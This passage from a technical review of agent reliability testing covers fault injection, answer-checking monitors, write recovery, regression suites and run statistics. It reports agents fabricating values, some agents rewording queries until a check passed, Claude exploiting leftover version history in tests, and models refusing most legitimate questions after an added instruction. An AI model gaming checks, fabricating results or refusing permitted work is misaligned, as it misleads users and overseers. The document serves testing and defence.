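| GPT-3.5 | 23 | 53 | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | 76 | 82 | 92 | 95 |
| Command-R | 16 | 14 | 62 | 64 |
| Command-R+ | 57 | 76 | 83 | 89 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 84 | 90 | 92 | 94 |

The disclaimer raised scores by an average of 12 points when the calculator was always wrong, but by only 4 when it was right half the time. The tasks differ, so the two gains are not strictly comparable, but there is good reason to expect the drop, because a model can only benefit from distrusting a tool that is always wrong, whereas distrusting one that is sometimes right can lead it to reject correct outputs. Sun and colleagues found that the smaller models rejected many correct outputs once they had been warned.

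Kraishan suggests another explanation for the contrast. The models with the calculator judged a single output on request, whereas Kraishan's agents had to notice the problem during a longer task. The wording also differed, since "this tool makes mistakes" is a stronger hint than "check the result". Perhaps most important, a model can often do a sum itself and compare, but an agent that asks how much fuel is in a car has nothing to compare the reply with unless an earlier message happens to contradict it. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so it isn't clear which matters most.

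Two later experiments fit the last explanation. Kaynar and colleagues added a clause telling agents to report unavailable data and never to state a value that no tool had returned. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, and from 15% to 6% when the system refused permission, but it rose from 38% to 40% when data was truncated. The instruction helped when the error was visible, but an agent that treats half a table as the whole table does not report the missing data. Dip and colleagues gave agents a checklist like Sun's for inspecting each result. The faults they injected leave no trace in the response, and wrong answers fell only from 74.0% to 72.3%.

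### Checks on the agent's answer

Instead of asking the agent to be careful, a harness can check its answer before the user sees it. Kaynar and colleagues built a safeguard called the Monitor, in which a second and stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watches the agent. Once an error has appeared, the Monitor reviews every step and can send the agent advice, such as to stop repeating a call that will never succeed. It may do this up to five times per run. When the agent submits an answer, the Monitor checks it:

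1. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the Monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
2. If the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that differs.
3. For other values, code searches the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none of its main values appears there.
4. If the answer has passed so far, a language model checks whether it addresses the question the user asked.

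The recalculation has to come before the search because a correct total usually doesn't appear in any tool output. After a rejection, the agent can revise and resubmit its answer once, so a mistaken rejection doesn't necessarily ruin a good run.

The first version of the Monitor rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones because it only had a model judge whether the answer was invented. Without the rows to add up, the model couldn't tell whether a revenue figure of $48,750 was more likely to be invented than one of $32,000. The revised Monitor checks whether the answer agrees with what the tools returned, which is a narrower test that code can perform.

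With the full Monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of faulted runs, and correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the final check by a language model, fabrication was 13.4% and correct recovery was 54.7%. The two Llama agents improved most, and the smaller one went from 19% to 39% correct. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

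It is hard to tell how much of this comes from checking answers, because the paper does not report separate results for the answer check and the Monitor's advice during the run. The advice comes from a model stronger than any of the agents, and the Monitor's instructions list recovery strategies for the same kinds of fault that the experiment injects. The advice also accounts for most of the cost, since the Monitor makes an average of 6.4 supervision calls in a run where the agent takes 11 steps.

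The Monitor helps least with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It starts reviewing steps only after an error, and truncated data cause no errors, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs. Its answer check also misses truncation, because when an agent receives half the rows and adds them up to $32,000, code that adds up the same rows gets the same total.

A harness can also check each tool result as it arrives. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes software that learns rules from clean responses, for example that a price is positive or that a returned name matches the one in the request, and warns the agent when a result breaks one. The test faults came from real production incidents and were written up by people who did not know what kinds of rule the software could express. The software caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured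 values, but only 6 of 27 in which the error was inside plausible text. It flagged 0.80% of 53,078 recorded responses from public tools. Some of the flagged responses had real problems, such as an error message inside a response marked as successful, so the false-alarm rate is below 0.80%.

The warnings did not measurably change how many tasks the agents completed, perhaps because the test tasks rarely depended on the damaged values. Wrong values spread to later steps in about one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those runs still passed.

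### Withholding values that fail a check

SilentGuard, a safeguard by Dip and colleagues, takes the decision away from the model altogether. It protects agents from the catalog that ignores search conditions. After each count, the harness sends extra queries that can expose the error, such as one for the human samples that are not frozen. If the counts don't add up, the harness tries once more, then removes the count from the response and tells the agent that the count could not be verified. If the agent reports an unverified count anyway, the harness rejects the answer. After two rejections, it answers on the agent's behalf that the count cannot be determined.

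The researchers compared this with weaker uses of the same check, on seven models with downloadable weights.

| What happens when a count fails the check | Wrong answers under faults | Range across models | Correct answers without faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0% | 32–87% | 84.9% |
| The agent gets a warning | 70.1% | 19–87% | 86.3% |
| The agent gets a warning and may say "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 83.5% |
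| The harness withholds the count | 1.7% | 0–4% | 84.9% |

A warning alone did little because the agents usually gave a number anyway. Permission to abstain made a large difference for some models and little for others. The permission also had to be backed by evidence from a check. When a prompt gave the same permission without any check, 73.3% of answers were wrong.

When a model judged the results and the harness blocked those it rejected, 70.8% of answers were still wrong. The figure fell to 6.1% when the judge also had access to the extra queries, but it was 71.2% when the judge had that access and could only advise the agent. The safeguard therefore needs both a check that can detect the fault and a harness that acts on the result.

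Hiding the failed value from the agent also matters. In one variant, the harness accepted only verified counts but left the failed one visible. The rate of wrong answers then ranged from 0.5% to 24.8% across models. Some agents kept rewording the query until a version passed the check, even though that version no longer answered the question.

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by giving none. Under faults, 95.8% of runs ended without a count, compared with 9.6% for the unprotected agent, and the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. What this costs in practice depends on how common faults are. If a quarter of tasks meet a fault, the published rates imply the following for 1,000 tasks:

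| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 678 | 221 | 101 |
| SilentGuard | 643 | 22 | 335 |

The user loses about 35 right answers and avoids about 200 wrong ones. That seems worthwhile for most purposes, although somebody has to deal with 335 unanswered questions instead of 101.

These figures apply to faults that the check can detect. The researchers also wrote six new types of fault after they had finished the safeguard, and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers also fell, from 38.9% to 19.0%. In one type, the catalog matched words by their stem and so counted too many records, but the check never fired because the overcounting was consistent and the sums still added up.

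In one variant, the harness repaired the count when the check failed, working it out another way instead of withholding it. On the 216 tasks with new faults, this variant returned 79 correct counts, compared with 41 for SilentGuard. It was also more dangerous, because it marked 49 wrong repairs as verified and a user could not have told them apart from the correct ones.

Sometimes a much simpler check is enough. In a test on nine real public databases, agents received documentation in which one filter had a slightly wrong name. Without a safeguard, 89.8% of answers were wrong. SilentGuard cut this to 21.3% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. Comparing each request with the database's published list of parameters did as well, with 21.0% wrong. That check runs before the query and can give the agent the valid names, so the agent can often correct the request and get the right answer.

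The effect of a safeguard also depends on the model. A warning cut wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but for GPT-5.6 Luna they rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. Telling the three GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency check themselves reduced wrong answers to 4.5%. However, correct answers on clean tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models now refused most questions. Testing the instruction only under faults would not have shown this drop.

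### When agents ignore a correct result

Making an agent more suspicious can cause the opposite error, in which it rejects a tool result that it should have used. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured how often this happens without any safeguard. The benchmark has 750 tasks that require a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each of these tasks, the tool returns a value, such as a share price, that differs from one the model may have memorized, and the agent should report the tool's value. Another 250 tasks need no tool.

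Models called the tool but ignored its result in 0.67% to 30.43% of tasks. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, and the 17 models outside the Llama family all stayed below 6%. A more common failure was not calling the tool at all, which happened in 12% to 29% of tasks. Models ignored results most often in finance. The median model outside the Llama family ignored 12.24% of results there and 0.68% in cybersecurity, as measured by a simple rule that looks for the tool's value in the answer. The rule can miss a faithful paraphrase, and the three graders that Soni used agreed least often on finance, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

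Soni's traps closely resemble the false search results that Yang and colleagues used, because in both tests the tool contradicts something the model may already know. An agent that trusts its memory fails Soni's test, where the tool's answer is scored as correct, but passes the one by Yang and colleagues, where it is scored as wrong. An agent should normally trust the tool for a share price and its memory for the first animal in orbit. A prompt that only makes the agent more skeptical of tools will probably lower its score on Soni's test and raise it on the other. A team that adds a safeguard against false values should therefore also test it on surprising but correct ones.

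### Recovering from an interrupted write

The safeguards so far concern what the agent reads. Writing is riskier, because a retry can repeat an action. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that sent every call twice and used the second response. It was the best method against faults that affected only the first call, but it repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run.

Suppose an agent adds a note to a customer's support ticket. The ticket system saves the note, but the reply gets lost. If the harness sends the request again, the ticket may get the note twice. If the harness instead assumes success, it will be wrong whenever the request was lost rather than the reply. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested a harness that combines three well-known remedies.

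Idempotency means that sending the same request twice has the same effect as sending it once. The harness attaches a unique key to each action, and the ticket system ignores a request whose key it has already processed. An action ledger is a permanent record in which the harness notes each action before sending it and marks it as complete afterwards. Reconciliation means asking the ticket system, after an interruption, what actually happened. With all three, the lost reply plays out as follows:

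1. The harness records the update in the ledger as "in flight" and sends it with its key.
2. The ticket system saves the note and the key. The reply gets lost.
3. The ledger still lists the update as in flight, so the harness knows that something is unresolved.
4. The harness asks the ticket system whether it has an update with this key.
5. If it has, the harness marks the update as complete. If it has not, the harness can safely send the update. If the ticket system cannot tell, the harness leaves the update marked as unresolved.

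Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux, comparing the full harness with three simpler ones and with versions that lacked one of the remedies. A separate record in the target system showed what had changed. The counts below come from different sets of faults, mainly crashes just after the change and requests delivered twice. They were the same on both platforms.

| Harness | Change made more than once | Change missing from the ledger | Harness unsure what happened |
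|---|---|---|---|
| Each simpler harness | 117/200 | 100/100 | 34/100 |
| Full harness | 0/200 | 0/170 | 0/100 |
| Without the ledger | 0/300 | 170/170 | 0/100 |
| Without reconciliation | 0/200 | 100/100 | 100/100 |

The last row is the reason for the paper's title. Without reconciliation, the key still prevented duplicates, but after every crash the harness could not determine whether the change had gone through, so an agent that depends on it would have to guess what to tell the customer. Removing the ledger reduced successful recoveries from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300.

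Xu could not confirm from these trials that the injected lost replies had occurred as planned, and so ran a follow-up with lost and delayed replies. The simpler harnesses repeated the change in 66 of 100 trials, and the full harness in none. The figure of 66 depends on the mix of operations in the test, so it doesn't indicate how often duplicates occur in practice. The simpler harnesses repeated every ticket update and every new alert. The third operation moves a case to a new status only if the case still has the old one. It was never repeated, because the second request no longer met that condition. Developers can often build such a condition into a tool.

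A repeated ticket update may also leave the same final text, so a test that checks only the final state would miss it. The duplicate may be harmless for a note but would not be for a refund. The test oracle therefore has to count the changes.

Recovery slows the harness. In clean trials on Linux, the simplest harness completed 319 operations per second and the full one 42, roughly a seventh as many. On Windows the figures were 20.6 and 3.0. This slowdown would be serious for a busy database, but less so for an agent, which often waits seconds for its model. On Windows, the median operation took about 91 milliseconds longer with the full harness, and the slowest 5% took over a second longer. The full harness also does not mark an action as complete until it has saved evidence of it. When the injector caused those saves to fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, even though the target system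 had often made the change.

The number of trials makes the study look stronger than it is, because every trial replayed the same 96 responses, which Xu had collected from two models for 24 invented cases. Replaying responses is a sensible way to test a harness, since every version receives the same requests, and it explains why most results are either none or all. Like an ordinary software test, it shows that the code does what its design intends. The results from the two platforms do not independently confirm each other, because both platforms used the same cases.

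The recorded responses also mean that no model ever reacted to a fault. A live agent that gets no reply may write a new request with slightly different wording. Xu's key depends on the action's identifier and exact content, so the ticket system would probably treat the reworded request as a new action and save a second note. A team that adopts this design should repeat the lost-reply test with its real agent and count the notes on the ticket.

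## Regression suites for changes to prompts, tools and harness

An edit to the prompt or the harness can break a working safeguard, so a team has to repeat its fault tests after each change. If the results are worse, the team then has to decide whether the agent has become less reliable.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, defines a regression as a fall in the probability of passing that exceeds a chosen margin:

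p_new < p_base − δ

p_base is the agent's chance of passing before the change, p_new is its chance after, and δ is the smallest loss the team cares about. With δ = 0.05, a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 counts as a regression, but a fall to 0.93 does not. A team has to estimate these probabilities from repeated runs, so Bhardwaj's test may also return "inconclusive".

Other things can look like a regression. Scores vary between runs, and a provider may update the model without telling its customers. Somebody may also have added hard tasks to the suite, which lowers the average score of an unchanged agent. Running the old and new versions of the agent on the same day and the same tasks controls for the last two problems. If the old version's score has dropped as well, the cause lies outside the team's edit.

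The average over a whole suite can also hide a regression. If a new prompt fixes eight flight searches and breaks three refunds, the average rises even though the agent has become worse at refunds. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares versions on "slices", groups of related tasks on which the agent performs consistently. A slice is large enough that one unlucky run matters little, but small enough for developers to see what has broken.

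### Regression tests and capability tests

Anthropic also describes capability tests, which an agent should often fail at first, so that developers have something to improve. Once the agent passes one reliably, the test can "graduate" to the regression suite, where tests should nearly always pass.

A high pass rate makes failures easier to interpret. If a team runs a task five times after a change, an agent that normally passes 98% of the time has only a 0.4% chance of failing two or more runs by chance alone, so two failures are strong evidence of a problem. For an agent that normally passes half the time, that probability is 81%, so two failures are little evidence of a problem. A test that the agent almost never passes cannot reveal a decline.

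Many fault tests have to start as capability tests. In ToolMaze, leading models completed fewer than 10% of tasks with quiet faults. A flight agent might at first pass the test with the false 13:00 departure in only 30% of runs. Suppose the developers then make the harness compare each new reservation with what the agent promised, and the agent passes 49 of 50 runs. They can now move the test to the regression suite, but somebody should first read a few trajectories to make sure the agent isn't passing by luck.

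### Three regressions in Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, none of which altered the model.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Reason for it | Why testing did not stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Long waits made the interface seem frozen | Internal tests showed only a slight loss of quality, which the company accepted |
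| Old reasoning removed from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster and cheaper resumption | A bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
| A prompt line limiting the length of messages | 16 to 20 April | The new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy | Several weeks of testing with a narrower set of evaluations found no regression |

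The second change was meant to remove old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of the bug, the harness also removed it on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. The agent kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' own use of the product all missed the bug. Anthropic then needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

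A test for this bug could start a session, move the clock forward by more than an hour, send several messages, and check that the last request to the model still contains all the reasoning written since the session resumed. The check is deterministic, could run with a simulated model, and would not have to judge the quality of the agent's work.

The prompt line told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in its final response, unless the task required more detail. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line. Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it ran or how often. With enough evaluations, one will show a 3% drop by chance, though the same drop in two models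 makes chance less likely.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The company began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not tell them from the usual variation in feedback.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing individual lines. It will apply prompt changes written for one model only to that model. More employees will use the exact public version, and the company will test changes that might reduce quality for longer and release them gradually. It is also giving its automated code reviewer access to more of the related code. When Anthropic reran the review of the faulty caching change with that access, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

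Wider tests might not have prevented the first of the three regressions. The company already knew that medium effort gave slightly worse results, and it misjudged how much its users would mind.

### Thirty-five releases with the same model

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the harness rather than the model, which users often blame when an agent gets worse. The researchers, at Queen's University in Canada, ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent from Alibaba, with the same model on their own server. Each release attempted 50 tasks twice, for a total of 3,500 runs. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports in which the repaired program has to pass the project's own tests.

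Across releases, the share of tasks solved averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend (rank correlation with release order 0.208, p = 0.231). Some of the earliest releases were among the best. Token use (tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes) rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest ones, an increase of about 70%, described in the abstract as "nearly double". The prompt and tool descriptions had grown by about 8%, and the agent took 18% more turns, each of which sends the whole conversation to the model again.

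In one case, version 0.1.5 came out a day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same share of tasks, 26%, but it used 52% more tokens and made 10.6 tool calls per task instead of 7.3. The developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how tool output reached the model. Both edits passed every automated check because none of the project's more than 300 tests measured how many tasks the agent solved or the resources it used.

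The clearest degradations in the study are of this kind, and they affect cost rather than the number of tasks solved. Its figures for single releases should also be read with caution. The discussion section gives the rise in version 0.1.5 as 139%, which does not match the token counts. One passage says version 0.5.0 solves 27% of the tasks and another says 32.5%, which is impossible with 100 runs.

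### What 50 tasks can detect

Ben Sghaier and colleagues report that the two runs of a task had the same result 87.7% of the time, and take this as proof that the differences between releases are real. It is better used to calculate how much of the difference could be chance. If a task has probability p of success, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The observed disagreement is 12.3%, so p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single run, averages about 0.0615. The standard error of a release's score over 100 runs is then

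√(0.0615 / 100) ≈ 2.5 percentage points,

and that of the difference between two releases is √2 times as large, about 3.5 points.

So two equally good releases can easily differ by up to 7 points. This design would detect a real drop four times out of five only if the drop were at least about 10 points. If the 3% drop in Claude Code means three percentage points, a test of this size would detect it only about one time in seven. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 1,070 runs per release, or 21 per task instead of 2.

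Comparing all 35 releases is more informative than comparing any two. If the releases were equally good, chance alone would typically put about 10 points between the best and worst scores. The actual gap was 16 points, so some of the differences are probably real. It is unclear whether the harness improved, because a correlation of 0.208 from 35 points is compatible with a slight decline or a fair improvement. The 600-second limit on each task may also have lowered the scores of later releases, which took more turns.

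Cost is much easier to measure than success rate, since every run gives a number instead of a pass or a fail. A suite of 50 tasks is therefore quite good at detecting that a harness change has raised costs, but poor at detecting a slight drop in the success rate. Including more tasks that the agent nearly always solves would make such drops easier to detect.

These results come from one harness and one fairly small model, but weak testing of harnesses is common. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the code that depends on the model's output in ten popular agents. Existing tests ran only 44% of the lines in this code on average. When the researchers planted small errors in it, the tests caught 33.6% of them, ranging from under 4% in RD-Agent, a research agent, to 71% in Kimi Code, a coding agent. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices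 and Gaps* (2026) likewise finds that agent projects mostly have conventional regression tests but test multi-step tool use much less systematically.

### Building the suite

A regression suite needs the tasks users depend on most, such as changing a flight or requesting a refund, and the tasks the agent has already failed. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, such as those in the bug tracker and support queue. That is enough early in an agent's development, because changes then tend to have large effects, but a mature agent needs more tasks or harder ones.

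Each task should have a reference solution that passes, which proves that the task is possible and that the oracle accepts a correct result. Each run should start from a clean copy of the environment. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs.

The next step is to pair each task with faults. For the flight change, a set might look like this:

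| Version of the task | Correct behavior |
|---|---|
| No fault | Book the trip through Atlanta |
| The first flight search times out | Try again, then book the same trip |
| The search stays unavailable | Say so and change nothing |
| The search shows the 1:00 departure as 13:00 | Find the true time before confirming, or correct the booking |
| The tool reports a change that never happened | Reread the reservation and do not confirm the change |
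| A true fare is surprisingly low | Offer it |

The last version catches agents that are too suspicious. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in its chatbot, and had to balance tests of when the model should search with tests of when it should not.

Running six versions of each of 30 tasks five times takes 900 runs. That is too many for every small edit, so a team may run all six versions only for tasks that write data and test the other tasks with two faults, one that raises an error and one that does not.

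Past incidents are valuable test cases but hard to reproduce, because the model may act differently the second time. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records each model call, tool call and routing decision in a run. A test can then replay some of these steps and run the others live with new code. In one example, a customer wants to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent requests the sale of 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The test replays the model's mistaken request and runs the trading tool live. It fails with the old tool, which carries out the sale, and passes with a repaired tool that refuses it.

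The researchers built six such incidents, and the tests gave the expected verdict on all six. This shows that the mechanism works, but little more, because the same people wrote the incidents, the repairs and the checks, and simulated the model. A replay also tests only the components that run live. The trading test can't be used to evaluate a new prompt, because the recorded request came from the old one. To test the new prompt, the team has to run the model again, and it may not repeat the mistake.

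### Choosing tests for each change

A useful rule is to run live whatever the change can affect and replay the rest. The table applies it to four common changes.

| What changed | Tests that need no live model | Tests with the live model | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Does the harness send the complete new text? | All core tasks and their faults, on every model that receives the prompt | The effect of each new line when removed |
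| Tool name, parameters or description | Replays of past calls to the tool | Tasks that use the tool, and tasks where a similar tool is the right one | Rejected calls, wrong arguments, use of the wrong tool |
| Model | Can the harness read the new model's tool calls? | The whole suite, with new clean runs as the baseline | Quiet faults, and whether the agent warns the user |
| Harness | All replays, plus interrupted and resumed sessions | Core tasks and faults, including long tasks | Tokens, lost messages, repeated writes |

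Changes to the documents an agent searches should also trigger the regression suite. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that updated documents or a new model version can change an assistant's behavior without any visible edit to the product's code.

When even the selected tests are too many to run, a team can run a sample and use the results to choose what to run next. Muse and colleagues built software that does this for agents that repair code. It sorts the tasks into slices using logs from the old version, and learns which patterns in the logs go with failure, such as jumping back and forth between reading, editing and testing. After a change, it runs a few tasks from every slice, estimates how much more likely failure has become, and ranks the slices for full testing. This found regressed slices sooner than a random order did,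 but a random order is a weak baseline. Running the tests related to the edited component might do as well, but the comparison did not include it.

### Checking the trajectory as well as the result

An agent can regress and still produce the right result. For example, the flight agent may book the right trip but no longer ask the customer first, or it may run eleven searches where it used to run seven.

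The obvious check is to require the same tool calls in the same order as before, but Anthropic found this too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designer did not foresee. It works better to state a few conditions that any valid route must meet. For the flight agent, they could be:

- the customer agrees before any call that changes the reservation;
- the agent changes the reservation only once;
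- after a timeout, the agent does not report success without a later successful call;
- the median run uses no more than 1.3 times as many tokens as with the previous version.

The last condition would have flagged version 0.1.5 of Qwen Code. This condition should apply to the median of many runs, since a single run can be long for harmless reasons.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) shows how to automate such checks. The researchers, from BMW and Amazon Web Services, record each model call, tool call and memory access as a separate entry, and a test searches for the relevant entries. They can also replace the model with prepared answers, which makes the test fast and repeatable. For example, a test might supply the model's request for a flight search and check that the harness calls the right tool and returns its result. Like a replay,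 such a test cannot show whether the real model would have requested the search.

### Damaging prompts and tools on purpose

A test suite may pass because it has no test for whatever the last edit broke. Mutation testing checks for such gaps by deliberately damaging the agent's prompt and tools, then running the suite on each damaged version, called a mutant. If a mutant passes every test, the suite probably doesn't cover what was damaged.

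Bhardwaj lists mutations for the different parts of an agent. A tester can delete an instruction from the prompt, reorder the instructions, replace a word with a synonym or add irrelevant text. Tools can disappear, change places in the list or get a misleading description. It is also possible to swap the model or cut the conversation short. For the flight agent, some of these would look like this:

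| Damage | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
| Delete the rule against changing basic economy tickets | A customer with such a ticket asks for another flight |
| Delete the instruction to ask before changing a booking | The check that agreement comes before the change |
| Delete the instruction to report unavailable data | The search stays unavailable |
| Swap the descriptions of the direct and one-stop searches | A customer accepts only direct flights |
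| Replace "customer" with "passenger" throughout | None |

The third mutant shows why a suite needs faults. The instruction about unavailable data applies only when a tool fails, so a suite of clean runs would pass with or without it. Someone tidying the prompt could delete the line without any test failing.

Random variation makes it harder to tell whether a suite has caught a mutant. Bhardwaj counts a mutant as caught if the suite's verdict changes, if the pass rate differs by a minimum amount and the difference is statistically significant, or if the distribution of outputs or of trajectory features shifts. The last criterion is risky for a regression suite. Replacing a word in the prompt with a synonym may harmlessly change the usual number of steps, and a suite that flags this is too sensitive. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, and no general method can identify all of them.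 A simple precaution is to include an unmodified copy of the agent among the mutants. The share of attempts in which the suite "catches" the copy is the suite's false-alarm rate.

*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) reports the largest experiment of this kind. It used 1,084 mutants of ten multi-agent systems, run 29,601 times in total with GPT-4.1 mini. A mutant counted as caught if at least two of three runs differed from the original's usual behavior. The table shows the share of mutants caught by three suites that imitate common practice, counting only changes in the agent's success or its sequence of steps.

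| Damage | Developer's quick check | One or two tasks per agent | Random 10% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's instructions cleared | 38% | 32% | 27% |
| A tool returns errors or malformed data | 73% | 26% | 11% |
| A ban on using a tool removed | 28% | 20% | 19% |

The quick check did well on broken tools mostly because it called more tools. The researchers generated all three suites by simple rules, so suites written by real developers may do better or worse. They also left out mutants that no test in their full set could reveal, including 10 of the 47 with cleared instructions, so the full set's score was perfect by definition.

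The low figures for removed bans are less alarming than they seem, because removing a ban in this experiment did not make the tool available, so the agent still could not misuse it. Other mutants made a forbidden call possible, and in 177 of them an agent made one in at least one test of the full set. The three suites caught between 40% and 56% of these mutants. An agent seldom tries something forbidden unprompted, so the tests need to include requests for forbidden actions.

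Deleting a prompt line to test the suite is the same experiment Anthropic ran when it removed lines to test the prompt, so one set of runs can serve both purposes. If the score falls, the line is useful and the suite covers it. If the score rises, the line is doing harm, as the limit on message length did. If nothing changes, either the line is unnecessary or no test depends on it, and the developers should find out which before they delete it. Testing every line of a 40-line prompt with a suite of 900 runs would take 36,000 runs, so it makes sense to begin with the lines that protect against faults and run only the tests that should fail without them.

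## How many runs a verdict needs

Suppose the flight agent normally passes a fault test in 90% of runs. A developer edits the prompt and repeats the test once, and the agent fails. If the edit did no harm, the agent still had a 10% chance of failing. If the edit lowered the pass rate to 80%, the chance was 20%. A developer who thought beforehand that one edit in ten does this much damage should now put the probability of damage at

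(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 18%.

A pass would have lowered it only to 9%.

Scores on whole tasks can vary even more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent configurations, unchanged, ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

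Some teams set the model's temperature to zero to remove this variation, but the scores varied about as much as before. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero it should always pick the most likely one, but tiny rounding differences in the hardware remain. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in the run that failed and "Let me check" in the run that succeeded.

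Temperature also affects how many tasks an agent solves. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. A team that does so may be testing the agent at settings that its customers never use.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe repeated runs of a task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k"), which Yao and colleagues introduced for customer-service agents, is the probability that all k succeed. If a team has run a task n times and counted c successes, the estimates are

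pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs has C(10, 3) = 120 possible groups of three runs, and 56 of these contain only successes. Its estimated pass^3 is 56/120, or 46.7%.

Simply cubing the success rate gives 0.8³ = 51.2%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this shortcut is too high on average, because it can count the same successful run more than once. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduced a benchmark of 507 business tasks, uses the shortcut because the exact formula gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes. That zero may be too low for a single task, but such errors cancel out across a suite, while the shortcut's errors don't.

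The estimates have to be calculated for each task and then averaged. The 42% chance of three straight successes mentioned earlier, for an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, assumes that all tasks are equally hard. The result changes if they are not:

| Tasks in the suite | Average success | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All succeed 75% of the time | 75% | 42% | 98% |
| Half always succeed, half succeed 50% of the time | 75% | 56% | 94% |

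Tasks in real suites usually vary in difficulty. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of Bjarnason and colleagues' tasks on average. If the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^5 (success in all five runs) would have been about 10% and pass@5 (success in at least one of five) about 99%. They were 49.1% and 76.2%. The agent solved about half the tasks nearly every time and about a quarter hardly ever, so most of the uncertainty came from the rest.

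For silent corruption, pass@k is the wrong measure. A second attempt helps only if somebody notices that the first one failed.

### Runs needed to detect a fall

A team has to choose what rates of false alarms and missed regressions it will accept. The examples below allow a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and require a 90% chance of detecting a real regression (90% power). The corresponding standard normal values are 1.645 and 1.282.

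Suppose the pass rate falls from 90% to 80%. If the team knows the old rate exactly, it needs

((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / 0.1)² ≈ 101 runs

of the new version. Usually the team has to measure the old rate too, and Bhardwaj gives the formula for that case:

(1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 214 runs of each version.

The same formula gives these figures for other changes:

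| Change | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| Pass rate falls from 98% to 88% | 107 |
| Pass rate falls from 90% to 80% | 214 |
| Pass rate falls from 60% to 50% | 420 |
| Pass rate falls from 90% to 85% | 745 |
| Silent corruption rises from 2% to 4% | 1,240 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes more than three times as many runs. The last row is the hardest case for a team that cares about silent corruption. Twice as many customers now receive wrong information without a warning, but these cases are so rare that 1,240 runs contain only about 25 of them before the change and 50 after it.

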